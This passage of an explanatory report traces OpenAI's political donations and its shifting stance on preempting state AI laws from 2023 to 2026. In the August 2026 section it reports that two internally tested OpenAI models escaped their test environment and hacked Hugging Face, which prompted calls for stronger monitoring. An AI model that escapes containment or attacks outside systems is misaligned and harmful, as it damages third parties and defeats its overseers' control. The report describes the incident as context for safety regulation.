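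The post also criticised astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one. Within days, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

About ten days after the post, Brockman told staff on Slack he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and had become such a distraction. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and "have no plans to donate more at this time." In a May interview, he had already said he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

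The message became public only on 30 September, when The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal reported it. Lovely's article followed on 2 October. Guardrails Alliance, the pro-regulation group, said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused the reversal.

Staff pressure is a plausible reason for Brockman's decision to stop giving, and his message suggests it. But the second payment was already late by the end of March, before the May meeting, so he may have had earlier doubts or other reasons to wait. Some of the backlash Yildirim describes came too late to explain his decision. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse Leading the Future's money, three months after he told staff he planned to give no more. He had also qualified that plan with "at this time," which leaves him free to change his mind.

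### Employees' gifts to the other side

Some employees used their own money to oppose Brockman's spending. Employees gave $379,000 to Bores, Wiener and a group supporting Bores, and seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

Those gifts come to about $594,000, so the Brockmans gave Leading the Future roughly 42 times as much. But many of the employees had given as much as the law allowed. In Transformer's tally from early June, seven of the eight OpenAI donors to Bores had given him the maximum of $7,000. Wolfe was one of them, and he also gave Wiener the maximum.

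Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that such workers are unusually free to go against their employer because their talent is hard to replace. That may also help explain why a few hundred thousand dollars and some Slack messages worried OpenAI's leadership.

### How personal were the gifts?

The public record supports OpenAI's claim that the money was personal. FEC records list Greg and Anna Brockman as the donors to Leading the Future, and no public filing shows a payment from the company. Leamer's texts are the main evidence against the claim, and both organisations dispute them.

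The claim that Leading the Future was separate from OpenAI is harder to accept. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped to shape the super PAC at the start and gave Brockman at least some advice on his political spending. Brockman also tied his donations to OpenAI's broader mission when he spoke to WIRED, according to Attack of the Fanboy's summary. Lehane may have acted privately, as OpenAI's policy allows, but an executive whose job is to influence AI policy can't easily do the same work for a super PAC as a private citizen. Politicians had good reason to suspect that the super PAC's views were close to OpenAI's, at least in 2025.

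It is less clear whether that influence lasted. Leading the Future and Build American AI both became more supportive of state safety laws in 2026, soon after OpenAI did. They may have been following OpenAI because it was a major donor's company, or they may have noticed that opposing every state law was unpopular. Brockman told staff in his June message that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He could have meant the super PAC's conduct or only the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

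## How has OpenAI's position on federal preemption of state AI laws changed?

OpenAI has wanted a single national standard for the most capable AI models since before its leaders made their large donations, but its view of what that standard should contain has changed a great deal. In March 2025 it proposed exempting AI developers from some state laws if they joined a voluntary federal programme. By June 2026 it wanted Congress to write mandatory safety rules modelled on state laws, and to override those laws once the federal rules were in place.

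### From licensing to opposing SB 1047

In May 2023, Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. Such an agency could have stopped a company from releasing a model.

The following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. It argued in a letter to the state legislature that the bill would hamper the industry's growth and global leadership, The Verge reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A company that wants national regulation can consistently support a federal licence and oppose a state safety law, but the federal licence was still only an idea when the legislature passed SB 1047.

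### March 2025: an exemption for volunteers

By early 2025 the big AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). Preemption was the first detailed proposal in OpenAI's submission to the White House of 13 March 2025, signed by Lehane (2025). Lehane counted 781 state AI bills that year and argued that such laws helped Chinese developers because states could enforce them more easily against American companies.

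Under the plan, companies would work voluntarily with the Commerce Department, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute (the body that became CAISI). The government would learn about new capabilities and risks and could test models on its own secure premises. In return, companies would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier path to federal contracts and protection from liability. That protection would include preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules.

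Fortune (2025) noted that the framework would not set rules. A developer could therefore have avoided a state's binding requirement by joining a federal programme that had no equivalent. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress, so states could keep legislating until then.

The submission was less clear about which state laws would be preempted. Lehane offered companies relief from all 781 bills, which covered subjects as different as discrimination and safety, but the only preemption he specified was for frontier model security.

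Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be very hard, and he favoured a single, light-touch federal approach. He also opposed requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model, which was close to the opposite of what he had proposed in 2023.

Meanwhile, some Republicans in Congress wanted a moratorium on state AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. It would have covered far more laws than the preemption Lehane had described, without requiring anything from companies in return.

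### August 2025: asking California to defer

Six weeks after that vote, OpenAI tried an approach that did not need Congress. California was considering SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting the EU's AI Act, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

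OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with CAISI, so it would have qualified on both counts. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) called for "clear national standards" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

California would have kept its law and chosen when to waive it, so this would not have been preemption, but the effect on a large developer could have been similar. Lehane had some grounds for saying the EU code overlapped with what California was planning. The CAISI option was much weaker, because a company could agree to have its models tested for national security risks without promising to publish anything or report accidents to the public.

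Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The law applies to large AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers at AI companies (Fortune, 2025).

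### Reverse federalism

The White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and ordered officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The White House sent Congress its preemption request in March 2026. In *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*, the pseudonymous blogger treeofwoe quotes a White House document, apparently the same request, that would have let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children. In April, Axios wrote in *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) that the request faced "an uphill climb" after repeated failures to preempt the states.

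In January, Lehane published OpenAI's agenda for midterm candidates, which included free access to basic AI tools and a national tracker of productivity gains (Jones, 2026, *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*). By May, he was openly pursuing his plan for a national framework through the states. Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, described a "backup strategy" of persuading Democratic-led states to pass laws that advanced the plan.

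Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". Large states pass similar laws, companies follow them everywhere because they cannot easily avoid those states, and Congress eventually copies the laws. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reports that OpenAI hired three people to work on state policy and had already influenced the California and New York laws.

The plan is based mainly on three laws. SB 53 set the basic disclosure rules, New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach, and Illinois's SB 315 added independent audits.

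### June 2026: federal rules first, then preemption

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law based on those three. Developers would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety plans, report critical incidents, protect unreleased models from theft and pay for a yearly independent audit. They would face penalties for breaking the rules and remain liable for severe harms.

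Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

With this framework in place, Congress would preempt "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks." States could still legislate on other matters, such as electricity, the environment and the protection of young people. In its policy agenda the next day, OpenAI (2026) again supported the state laws for now, and preemption once there is a comprehensive federal law.

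The blueprint would preempt nearly the same kinds of state law as OpenAI's March 2025 plan, but it changed what companies would have to do in return. The earlier plan exempted companies that volunteered to cooperate, whereas the blueprint put binding duties on every frontier developer. Altman's 2023 position would have let the government block a model's release, but the blueprint still did not give it that power.

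In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticises AI companies over safety, called the document "highly reasonable" and well above expectations. The policy analyst Dean Ball also thought it reasonable, partly because he thought giving the tests to a civilian agency made them less likely to become a licensing system.

Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, were wary of the preemption clause. Congress might weaken state rules that Mowshowitz already considered weak, or the executive branch might not enforce them. If Congress preempted every state law on frontier risk and never acted again, the public would have given up a lot for modest transparency.

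The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned in its markup of the blueprint that state laws could be preempted before the federal system was ready to replace them. Congress can preempt state laws as soon as it passes a bill, but the federal system would depend on tests, definitions and qualified auditors that did not yet exist. OpenAI's wording, "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", could prevent this gap, but only if "in place" means that the framework is operating and not just enacted.

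A bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan appeared in the same week and would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, posted on 15 July, Lehane (2026) called the draft "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were worthy of support.

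But in the same post, Lehane wrote that states should keep to the elements the three laws had in common, or risk "policy creep" and a confusing patchwork. He also wanted them to leave highly technical reviews and major national security risks to federal experts. Reverse federalism, as he described it that July, meant that states could lead as long as they all took much the same approach.

### August 2026: asking for a stronger SB 53

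Five weeks later, OpenAI asked California to go further than the other states. In late July, two models it was testing internally had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

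OpenAI's global affairs team then wrote on LinkedIn that California should amend the law. The changes would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including attempts to get past another organisation's security, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this "a surprising 180", because OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

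Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from competition, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the monitoring. OpenAI had made much the same point about compliance costs in its letter to Newsom. But SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with $500 million in revenue, so the extra costs would fall mostly on OpenAI's largest rivals unless California also lowered that threshold. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be needed.

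### September 2026: mandatory national rules and four state bills

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The rules would apply to the few well-funded labs building the most advanced systems and would become stricter as models became more capable. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned and states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" in the meantime.

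Lehane also announced support for four California bills:

- SB 813 would set up a way to approve independent organisations that assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and to meet standards of independence and transparency.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and audits for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, follow federal screening standards, to make AI-assisted biological attacks harder.

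All four bills had already passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom, so OpenAI's support came too late to help them pass, but it could still have influenced him. For example, OpenAI had backed SB 1119 in a letter to him on 28 August. Lehane said OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

The post didn't mention preemption, but Lehane pointed readers to the June blueprint as the path to a federal law, so OpenAI hadn't necessarily dropped the idea. The emphasis had changed since July, though. Lehane now wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", and that OpenAI would support serious proposals even if it would have designed them differently.

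### November 2026: limits agreed between labs

OpenAI also began to propose limits that did not depend on legislation. In September, Altman said the company would slow AI down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared limits on AI development. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that the limits could rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

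On 30 November, Altman and Brockman set out a broader plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI labs would agree on limits to how far the most advanced AI could exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the plan did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs followed the rules or what would happen to a lab that broke them. The plan leaves the question of state and federal power as it was in September, since an agreement between companies cannot override a state law.

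### Where preemption stands in Congress

Congress had not passed a general preemption of state AI laws by early December 2026. Senate Commerce Committee members held bipartisan talks in September, which OpenAI supported more than anyone else, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Two days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to pass legislation before the midterms was essentially gone.

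The election changed the likely terms of federal preemption. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democratic gains, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that Trump, whose administration prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. A federal law that overrides the states would therefore probably need safety requirements strong enough to win over Democrats but limited enough for Trump to sign. OpenAI's June blueprint is close to that kind of compromise.

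### Did OpenAI change its mind or its tactics?

OpenAI gives two reasons for its new approach, that AI became more capable and that Congress was deadlocked.

The first explanation fits August and September 2026 well. OpenAI's models had just hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI asked for rules aimed at that kind of incident. The hack cannot explain the June blueprint, which came almost two months earlier, although OpenAI did refer in the blueprint to early signs that AI was speeding up its own development.

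Deadlock in Congress explains why OpenAI turned to the states, but not why it went from favoring voluntary cooperation to supporting mandatory rules. A less flattering explanation for that change is that states had already begun passing their own laws. OpenAI had to follow SB 53 anyway, and supporting similar laws elsewhere added little to its costs while reducing the risk of stricter ones being passed.

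Critics see more continuity. The blogger jeanne-s argues that whenever a binding rule comes up, OpenAI opposes it, tries to weaken it or supports a gentler alternative. That fairly describes the company's record on SB 1047 and its lobbying on SB 53, but not its actions in the summer of 2026, when it asked California to make a binding law stricter and backed four more bills.

Stan (2026) criticizes the industry on different grounds, arguing in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that its real concern is who writes the rules. As evidence, Stan cites both Lehane's work in the states and Brockman's funding of Leading the Future, which was campaigning to override state laws. The July warning about "policy creep" supports this view. The August request is harder to explain, because a stricter SB 53 would have made California's rules differ from those of New York and Illinois,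 creating the patchwork OpenAI says it wants to avoid.

The broader claim that OpenAI wants to shape whichever rules apply is almost certainly true, but the same is true of nearly any large company facing regulation. The claim is also compatible with OpenAI's own explanation, because a company can become more worried about its technology and still prefer rules it helped to write.

Axios suggested in April that AI companies can propose sweeping federal policies because they know Congress is unlikely to pass them. That is a reason to give OpenAI's support for state bills more weight than its blueprints, because a governor could sign those bills within weeks. Calvin made a similar distinction that month, telling Fortune (2026) that an earlier set of OpenAI policy ideas was "a real improvement" but also pointing to OpenAI executives' part in Leading the Future.

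A better test would be whether OpenAI accepts a rule that could seriously constrain it. In 2023, Altman proposed that a particular government body should have the power to stop a release, but OpenAI has not yet made a similar proposal. Its rival Anthropic made one eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI's response to a strong federal bill that lets states pass stricter laws would also be informative.

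### What stayed the same

Since 2023, OpenAI has consistently preferred national rules for the most capable models and has treated state laws as an obstacle to them or a temporary substitute. Throughout 2025 and 2026, it has argued that the federal government is better placed than the states to test for national security risks, and that small developers should not face the same burdens as large ones. The main change is that OpenAI now says states should keep acting until Congress replaces their rules with binding federal ones.

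| Date | What states could do meanwhile | What would apply nationally | Which state laws would fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Carry on until Congress acted, though OpenAI objected to their bills | A voluntary partnership with the federal government | Laws on frontier model security, for companies that joined |
| May 2025 | Altman gave them no particular role | One light-touch federal approach | Not specified |
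| August 2025 | Pass laws, but accept the EU code or a federal agreement as compliance | Existing voluntary agreements with CAISI | None, but California would waive its rules for companies that qualified |
| June 2026 | Pass laws similar to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Mandatory safety rules and CAISI evaluations, with no power to block a release | Laws on the same frontier safety risks, once the federal framework was in place |
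| August 2026 | Strengthen SB 53 | No new federal proposal | None |
| September 2026 | Keep raising standards, including through the four California bills | Mandatory rules based on a model's capabilities | Not mentioned, but the June blueprint still stood |
| November 2026 | No change | Limits agreed between AI labs, with no named enforcer | None, as the plan was not legislation |
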